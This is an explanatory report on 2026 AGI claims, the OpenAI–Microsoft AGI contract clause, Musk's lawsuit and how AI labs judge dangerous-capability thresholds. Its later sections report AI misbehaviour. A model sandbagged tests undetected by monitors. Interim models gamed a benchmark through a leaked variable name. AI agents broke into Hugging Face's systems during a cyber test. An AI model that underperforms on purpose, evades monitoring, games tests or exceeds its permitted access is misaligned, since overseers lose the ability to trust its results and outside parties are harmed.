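In March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang whether AGI was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells most of the advanced chips that AI companies train their models on, so he gains when people believe that AI is close to doing everything. Fridman supplied the definition of AGI, which he called "ridiculous". According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he meant an AI able to "essentially do your job", which meant starting, growing and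 running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars.

"I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI."

When Fridman asked whether an AI could really run such a company, Huang called it possible but narrowed the claim: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an AI agent making a simple app that a few billion people would use for 50 cents each before the business folded. Two billion customers at that price would bring in $1 billion in revenue, but Fridman had asked what the company would be worth, and a business about to close is not worth its past sales.

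Huang did not name any company that an AI had built. He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Fridman had first asked about an AI that could do Huang's job of running Nvidia, but Huang said yes only to one that could make a short-lived hit app.

A single hit would also be poor evidence of ability. Suppose 100,000 agents each release an app, and each app has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a hit. The chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.99999^100,000, or about 63%. One of these agents would probably pass Fridman's test, though none of them could run a successful company in any useful sense.

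Fortune (2026) called the test "a very unusual metric" and noted that Huang's remark had made headlines. Still, the test was a definite standard, and Huang did not give one in September.

### Brockman and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He expected people to look back on this as roughly the time AGI was created, and thought "it might be about this model". He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios quoted in its headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) also quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there."

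Brockman didn't present this as OpenAI's official position. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* relays a report from The New Stack in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, referring to the company's earlier agreement with Microsoft. He described it instead as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Axios reported that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI.

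Brockman explained his view more fully in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He recalled that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and said "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought AI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with "the previous model", Astra or the next one. This is a prediction about public opinion that a survey could test, but he gave no figures.

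Brockman came closest to setting his own standard when he described a system that can learn from its user and adapt to what that person needs. He considered it a detail whether the system remembers by changing the model itself or by writing notes in a file, and he was impressed by how far notes had taken current models. Hendrycks and colleagues give no credit for such workarounds, so a model that relies on notes could meet Brockman's standard and score zero on their scale for long-term memory storage.

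Fortune (2026), reporting on the launch, says Brockman also linked the start of the AGI era to computer use, the ability to operate ordinary software as a person does. Anthropic had offered a trial version of this in 2024, so if computer use marks the beginning of AGI, the threshold must depend on how well a system does it. Brockman did not specify the level of performance required.

OpenAI was starting to sell the model and had an obvious interest in excitement about it. Siegler found the comments flippant and thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had himself recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Brockman's hedges make his statement more honest than a flat announcement, but they also mean that no test result could contradict it.

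### "AGI has arrived"

Three days after the launch, Huang posted on X that "AGI has arrived". He congratulated OpenAI but did not define AGI. The Free Press Journal reports that he also credited Nvidia's hardware, saying OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell systems and that 400,000 more Nvidia processors would come online.

Huang had already said in March that "we've achieved AGI". If that was true by the standard he had in mind in September, AGI could not have arrived with Astra, so he must have changed the standard or never had one. TechSpot (2026) noted that the September declaration was his second of the year and said both sounded like an attempt to sell chips. Huang could still be right, but readers have little reason to give weight to an unsupported claim from someone who profits if they believe it.

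The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026) reported that the stock market did not react.

### Checking Astra against older tests

The AGI Society, which is linked to a research conference and a journal on the subject, published the most systematic response, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, on 10 September 2026. The paper noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. It therefore compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed.

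Many of those tests involve things that nobody had tried with Astra. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires machines to do the jobs that people are paid to do. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from its design. The AGI Society's only evidence on the Lovelace Test and Turing's imitation game came from earlier GPT models.

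Astra's scores on newer tests were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems; 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The low scores don't show that Astra is below human level, since people may find some of these tests hard too, but they also don't support treating one high score as a measure of general ability.

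Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it. This matters for the claim that Astra was AGI because, as the AGI Society rightly concluded, results from several systems do not show what any one of them can do.

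The difference can decide whether a system passes. On a test of ten tasks with a pass mark of eight, one model might solve tasks 1 to 5 and another tasks 4 to 8. Counted together, they solve eight and pass, although each solves only five alone. If the developer combines them in a product that picks the right model for each task, that product solves eight and deserves to pass. But someone has to build and test it first, because it may send a task to the wrong model.

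This criticism also applies to the article in *Nature*. Its tiers group "current LLMs" almost as one candidate, but GPT-4.5 produced the best-known Turing test result and other models won the Olympiad medals. The AGI Society's own comparison also uses results from older GPT models, though it labels them. A newer model may well be better at most things but worse at passing for human, particularly if nobody trained it or told it to try.

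### What researchers said

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, described Astra's results on it as meaningful progress towards generalisation but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize deserves some credit for this restraint, since an organisation that runs a benchmark has something to gain from saying that its test detects AGI.

Gary Marcus answered Huang with a standard that predated Astra. He and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had chosen ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. Marcus is a long-standing sceptic with a stake in being right, but both men accepted the tasks and the pass mark in advance, which limits how far he can change the standard.

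Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He offered to eat his hat if people failed to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra can't. Walsh's standard of "all" abilities is stricter than the four academics' "almost all", which a system could meet while still failing a few tasks that a child can do.

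Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that Astra had not achieved AGI because nobody has a stable enough definition to judge it by. The lack of a definition is a good objection to Brockman and Huang, but it makes it reasonable to conclude only that the claim has no clear meaning yet, not that it is false. Her argument was stronger when she questioned OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" by asking which humans, at what, and with which tools.

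Some researchers thought AGI had arrived much earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. Like Morris and colleagues, he treats generality and level of ability as separate, so an early language model could be general without being very good. His employer also sells AI, but his definition dates AGI to years before Astra, so it does not favor any new product.

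Two researchers who helped found the study of AGI disagreed with him. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet or use so much computing power on simple questions. Ben Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it lacked a creative spark and only did things he could do himself, but faster. His complaint partly supports the claim that AGI has arrived, because a machine that does an expert's work faster is roughly what many people mean by human-level. But users mostly give a model the kind of work they already do, so their experience is weak evidence of its range.

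### Facts or a word?

One way to test whether a disagreement is about a word is to ban the word and see what people still argue about.

| Who | Has AGI arrived? | Standard | Could a test change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four academics | Yes | Breadth and depth like an individual person's | To some extent, but they set no pass mark |
| Feser | No | Grasping concepts and reasoning with them | No |
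| Huang in March | Yes | Building a billion-dollar company, however briefly | Yes |
| Brockman | Personally, yes | Roughly, learning from users and adapting to them | Only after he says how well |
| Huang in September | Yes | None given | No |
| Agüera y Arcas | Yes, years ago | An open-ended range of tasks | Yes, but the result is hardly in dispute |
| Marcus | No | Eight of ten agreed tasks | Yes |
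| Walsh | Doubts it | All human cognitive abilities | Yes |
| Bach | No | Learning well from far less data | Yes, but the result is hardly in dispute |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Bach both know that language models can attempt almost any task in text, and that they learn from far more writing than a person could read in a lifetime. Agüera y Arcas cares about the range of tasks, while Bach cares about how much text the models need to learn them. Most of the people in the table could agree that the newest models do some expert work well and still make odd mistakes. Hardly anyone claimed that a single accepted test exists. The four academics denied that there is a bright line, Brockman called the idea of AGI fuzzy, and Walsh doubts that there will ever be one test.

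Feser would still disagree under the ban. He thinks that understanding really differs from imitation and that machines only imitate. This dispute isn't about how to use a word, but no experiment that he or his opponents have proposed would resolve it.

A few disagreements are factual. One is whether an AI agent has founded and run a company worth a billion dollars, and Huang gave no example. Marcus and Brundage's tasks can be given to an AI system and graded. Walsh's prediction is the easiest to check, because it only requires giving Astra and some eight-year-olds a list of simple tasks chosen in advance.

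## What happened when a contract depended on AGI being declared?

From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft rights that would shrink or end once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies rewrote this "AGI clause" several times before replacing it with fixed dates, and OpenAI never publicly invoked it.

### The 2019 contract

In 2019, Microsoft put $1 billion and computing infrastructure into OpenAI in exchange for access to its technology, according to The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The deal did not cover AGI itself. OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", and Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, identifies that phrase as the first public trace of the AGI clause.

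The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is almost the wording of OpenAI's charter, which also leaves "most" undefined. But the contract has "a system" where the charter has "systems", so on a strict reading, OpenAI could not have claimed AGI by adding up the results of several specialised models.

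OpenAI's board had the power to decide whether AGI had been reached. The Information reported that Microsoft's only risk was that the board might decide the technology could outsmart humans and cut off Microsoft's access to it. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

Microsoft gave up little by conceding a right that nobody expected to matter. But by 2023 it had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, according to trial testimony reported by Quartz (2026), and had built products such as its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models. A vote by OpenAI's board to declare AGI could now threaten both the investment and the products.

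### The $100 billion test

Only press reports describe the next version. In December 2024, The Information wrote that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would be achieved only once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. That sum was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as a condition added to the older wording about valuable work.

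Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* called the test "patently ludicrous". It is ludicrous as a description of intelligence, but it makes more sense as a financial term. OpenAI had capped its early investors' earnings, and the test defined AGI as the point where OpenAI could pay them up to that cap. Microsoft would therefore lose its rights only when it could expect to be paid in full.

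The reported wording was still ambiguous. The Information referred to OpenAI's *ability* to generate $100 billion in total profits, over an unstated number of years. Thurrott assumed that OpenAI had to earn the full amount in a single year, and concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever". An auditor can check past profits, but judging whether a company is able to earn $100 billion requires a forecast, and an optimistic board could have produced one. If only actual profits counted, the wait would have been long, because OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029. If it earned $10 billion a year from then on, it would need ten years to reach the total.

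The profit test apparently did not change who decided whether AGI had been reached. *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* says that OpenAI alone made that decision until October 2025.

Reports conflict on what Microsoft would have lost if AGI had been declared at this stage. According to The Decoder, an unnamed source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. That is hard to reconcile with The Information's report that OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access. In its own summary that January, Microsoft (2025) said that its access to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) and its revenue-sharing arrangements would continue through 2030. The companies have not published the 2023 agreement, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

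### An expert panel without experts

In October 2025, OpenAI converted its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh its mission as well as its shareholders' interests. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. The same day, OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of a new agreement with Microsoft. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.

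The new terms broke the old all-or-nothing clause into pieces with different end points.

| Term | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive IP rights, and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | At AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | 2032, including models made after AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first |
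| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | When the panel verified AGI |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's IP to build AGI | When OpenAI declared AGI |

(Azure is Microsoft's cloud service. The API is the connection through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.)

Microsoft could no longer lose access to the models before 2032. But the published terms set no fallback date for the revenue share, so OpenAI might have gone on paying for as long as the panel did not confirm AGI. Read literally, the last row also means that a declaration by OpenAI would have freed Microsoft from the computing limits even if the panel then rejected it. The full contract may deal with this.

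*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* noted that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or how they would choose its members. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that they had published no criteria, and that chief executives Sam Altman and Satya Nadella gave no definition or timeline when they appeared together on a podcast. The announcement set no deadline for the panel's decision and did not mention an appeal.

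On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their deal still stood. According to OpenAI (2026), the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged. The statement did not describe either in detail. The 2019 wording was still secret, so readers could not know whether the panel would apply that wording, the profit test or something newer.

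The panel almost certainly never met. It had nothing to do until OpenAI declared AGI, and OpenAI made no public declaration while the panel existed. There is no public record of any members, criteria or meetings, though the companies may have chosen members privately.

Even a well-chosen panel could only have rejected a declaration that came too early. Under the published terms, it could not have announced that OpenAI had built AGI without declaring it.

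### What each version rewarded

*OpenAI has an AGI problem* argued in October 2025 that OpenAI had an obvious reason to declare AGI early, to regain control of its technology, and that Microsoft had an equally obvious reason to obstruct the declaration.

| Version | Who judged | What OpenAI could gain by declaring early | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 contract | OpenAI's board | Control of its technology | Its need for Microsoft's money and computers |
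| 2023 agreement, as reported | OpenAI | The same, if Microsoft's rights did lapse | It had to claim the ability to earn about $100 billion |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, then the panel | An end to revenue sharing, exclusivity and research rights | The panel might say no |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms | – |

For about six years, OpenAI had the sole power to declare that it had reached AGI, and it did not use it. One explanation is that no system came close to the definition. Another is that OpenAI depended on Microsoft, its largest backer, so its board could hardly announce that Microsoft's rights had expired. The same article reports that the 2025 restructuring needed Microsoft's approval, and that OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it had not converted by the end of the year.

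The panel reduced what OpenAI could expect to gain by declaring AGI. Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI expects to pay Microsoft $6 billion a year for another four years. If its board decides alone, a declaration today saves $24 billion. If a panel has to agree, and OpenAI puts the chance of that at 25%, the expected saving falls to $6 billion. OpenAI also faces a 75% chance of an embarrassing public rejection. The declaration is worth making only if a rejection would cost OpenAI less than $8 billion, since 0.25 × 24 = 0.75 × 8.

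The panel therefore reduced the expected gain from a premature declaration but did not remove the incentive to make one. It also gave both companies a strong interest in who sat on it, because any change in that 25% would gain or lose them money.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI slightly reduced the conflict. If a verdict that AGI had been reached saved OpenAI $10 billion in payments to Microsoft, Microsoft's share of the gain as a shareholder would be about $2.7 billion, leaving it about $7.3 billion worse off.

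### The retreat to dates

Under the amendment of 27 April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether AGI had been declared. They would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still last through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. The companies did not publish the cap, but GeekWire cites a report by The Information that puts it at $38 billion. If OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue, the rate Thurrott gives, it would reach that cap after $190 billion in sales.

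The announcement does not contain the term AGI, so the end of the clause is an inference, though a safe one. Willison inferred it from the phrase about technology progress, and Field (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel was also dropped, along with any formal duty on OpenAI to announce AGI. The only point left unclear is Microsoft's access to research methods, which the panel could have ended early under the October terms and which the April announcement does not mention. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in September that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

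The difficulty of defining AGI may not be why the companies gave up the clause, though both chief executives had lost patience with the word. Altman called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* contrasted his remark with the billions of dollars that then depended on the term. The companies had reportedly been considering dropping the clause since 2024.

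The companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to amend the contract. According to The Information, as cited by The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, OpenAI wanted to sell its products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft feared that this would breach the Azure contract. Altman and Nadella then reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. Exame connects the amendment to OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public, and those investors would want to know when OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stop. The amendment also changed several terms unrelated to the definition of AGI, such as Microsoft's payments to OpenAI.

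The dispute over Amazon explains the timing better than the difficulty of defining AGI does, since the term was no vaguer in April than it had been in October. But that difficulty helps explain why a date replaced the clause. Contracts often include vague terms like "reasonable efforts", which courts apply by looking at earlier cases and common practice, but AGI had neither. Once the companies were renegotiating anyway, a date let them calculate how long the payments would last, which removed Microsoft's fear that they would end early and OpenAI's fear that they would never end.

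Using a date also has a drawback, because it doesn't reflect what the technology can do. Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft had no rights to AGI because OpenAI thought such a system should benefit everyone. Under the 2026 terms, if OpenAI builds AGI in 2029, Microsoft may sell it.

### Musk asks a court to decide

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board three years later. He now owns xAI, a competitor. In early 2024 he sued OpenAI, claiming that it had broken a "founding agreement" to develop AGI for the benefit of humanity. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reports that he also alleged GPT-4 had already reached AGI. If so, Microsoft's licence did not cover GPT-4, because it applied only to pre-AGI technology.

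Musk was in effect asking a court to make the declaration that the contract left to OpenAI's board. Siegler thought it "wild" that a jury would have to settle the definition of AGI, since its members would probably know very little about the technology. Musk's argument looked weak under the contract's wording, though he could not have quoted it then. GPT-4 did not outperform people at most paid work, and Google DeepMind researchers put the best language models of 2023 at the lowest level on their scale.

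Musk withdrew that case in June 2024, before any judge had ruled on the point, and sued again in federal court that August. Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit* reports that in 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claim that OpenAI had breached an express contract but allowed one based on an implied contract, which a court infers from how people behaved. In January 2026 she also left a jury to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its responsibilities to donors, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

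By the time of the trial, the dispute was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, and Microsoft's power over AGI was mainly background. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists a text message from May 2023 in which Musk worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI".

The jury found against Musk on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours. It decided that his claims came too late because he had known about the conduct at issue for more than three years before he sued (Michigan Public, 2026). The claim against Microsoft also failed, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The Conversation's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* points out that a verdict of this kind concerns timing and leaves open whether the complaint was right. The jurors did not have to decide what AGI is or whether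 GPT-4 qualified.

Musk said he would appeal, but The Conversation expects the appeal to be decided on a similarly narrow legal question. Even a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have come too late to affect Microsoft's future rights to models and products, because Microsoft and OpenAI had amended the licence three weeks before the verdict.

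## Who decides inside an AI company that a dangerous capability has been reached?

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the company itself decides whether a model has become dangerously capable. Outsiders can test the model and advise the company, but they have no vote. OpenAI never invoked its AGI clause, but it has declared several of its own safety thresholds crossed, and in August 2026 it delayed parts of a model's development because of one.

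Each company publishes its rules in a safety policy, also called a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

### How OpenAI reaches a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability. OpenAI includes an area only if it can measure the ability and describe how AI might cause severe harm there, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new and either immediate or irreversible. Each area has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and one at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented one.

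| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training make known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
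| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman AI researcher or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets "indicative" scores in advance. A model that reaches such a score may have crossed the threshold. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals, and it uses the best harness available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. If doubts remain, it can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to get dangerous help from the model.

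Good indicative scores are hard to choose. One of OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold in biology gave a model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. OpenAI surveyed 20 experts and set the indicative score at 30%. Exactly one protein in each set was a true binder, but the model was not supposed to know that. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), some interim versions of the model worked it out because the name of a software variable contained the phrase "single_true". A model that knows this can score 20% by guessing, which is two-thirds of the way to the indicative score without any knowledge of biology. OpenAI has retired the test. (Astra itself scored 0.0%.)

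The test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that more evidence is needed. It is supposed to weigh all the evidence and is not bound by the scores. It also assesses the safeguards, but it can only make recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and can decide without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

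A model that reaches OpenAI's High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself writes.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, took effect on 26 May 2026 and was the eighth version since September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). The policy now relies mainly on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the combined risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.0 lists the capability thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry.

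Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has reached a dangerous capability, but it is overseen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint members of Anthropic's board. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Neither power lets the trust reverse a finding, although its ability to appoint directors gives it other ways to apply pressure.

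Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. The company runs early-warning tests, then makes a broader assessment and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough, before the company can deploy the model broadly.

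Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to involving outsiders only "where required or appropriate". The April 2026 version added a second kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels", in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes this addition but calls the new governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement.

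### Acting before there is proof

Developers often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under the usual burden of proof, someone has to show that the model has the dangerous ability before safeguards apply. Under a precautionary designation, the developer instead treats the threshold as crossed unless it can show that the model lacks the ability, so inconclusive results lead to safeguards.

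Reversing the burden can change the decision even when a model does badly on a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon. Its test detects 70% of models that have this ability and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. The test does not flag the new model. The chance that the model has the ability anyway is

(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 12.5%.

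If declaring a capability too late does nine times as much harm as declaring it too early, a developer should act once the probability that the model has the capability reaches 10%. Here the probability is 12.5%, so the developer should apply the safeguards despite the test result. A developer that waits for proof would release the model as usual.

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user, and rated it High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it activated the safeguards anyway. In June, it had described the extra safeguards, testing and security it was putting in place as its models approached the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

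That preparation made the designation much easier to make. A company with safeguards ready gives up little by treating a model as High, but if it treated a model as Critical before it had a standard for Critical models, its own policy would require it to halt development.

"Cannot rule out" is also a matter of judgement. A strict reviewer might want the chance of danger to be below 1%, while a relaxed one might accept 20%, and OpenAI's framework gives no figure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, similarly argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it does not say how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

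The case for reversing the burden of proof gets stronger as models learn to hide what they can do. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests, the model could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that this evidence comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. Still, a low score is weaker evidence of safety if the model could hold back without anyone noticing.

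### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. The assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

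The announcement still led OpenAI to pause internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and to extend automated monitoring to every use of the model with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), if the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is reversed here too. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

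On 1 September, OpenAI declared Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it had rated at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but OpenAI thought Astra might remember some of these flaws from its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test with 20 newer flaws, on which Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

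The best evidence came from OpenAI's own security experts, who asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They gave it a goal, the source code, standard tools and up to 64 subagents. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. Adapting the attack to that release took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

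Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts tested Astra on different targets and under different conditions. For example, they gave it web access, while Irregular gave it no access to the public internet.

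The threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's expert tests covered two hardened targets. A company that wanted to avoid declaring the threshold crossed could have cited the word "many" and Irregular's results. OpenAI's declaration therefore seems reasonable, and it is good evidence that developers don't always interpret their own rules in the way most convenient to them.

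OpenAI's next steps are harder to judge. Under its framework, a Critical model requires a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical, so the rule did not strictly apply, and some work on the model continued under tighter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, so it never publicly described the model as Critical and its safeguards as inadequate at the same time. It released Astra two days after the post.

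In a separate incident in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI then paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It also held back a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. Because the company was responding to both the incident and Astra's test results, outsiders can't tell how much of the delay the threshold caused.

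The early designation also led OpenAI to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged these limits would block some legitimate work by defenders to fix security flaws.

### Deciding that a model has not crossed a threshold

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released on 22 September 2026, had reached the company's CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. CB-1 covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with new ones. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds in biology differ in a similar way.

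The finding on CB-2 is harder for outsiders to check, because even many failed attacks can't prove that a model is safe the way one working attack can show that it is dangerous. Outsiders also need to know what result would have counted as dangerous, and the threshold had changed only four months earlier. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy revised the definition of help with new weapons, a change that Anthropic said would "better track the threat model of concern". The new definition may well be better, but a finding under it can't be compared directly with one under the old definition.

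OpenAI's biology tests for Astra show how much judgement a negative finding can involve. In one test, the model has to predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI set the indicative score at 9.40, partly on the basis of a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 13.13, which is much worse. OpenAI admits that setting a threshold for this task is difficult.

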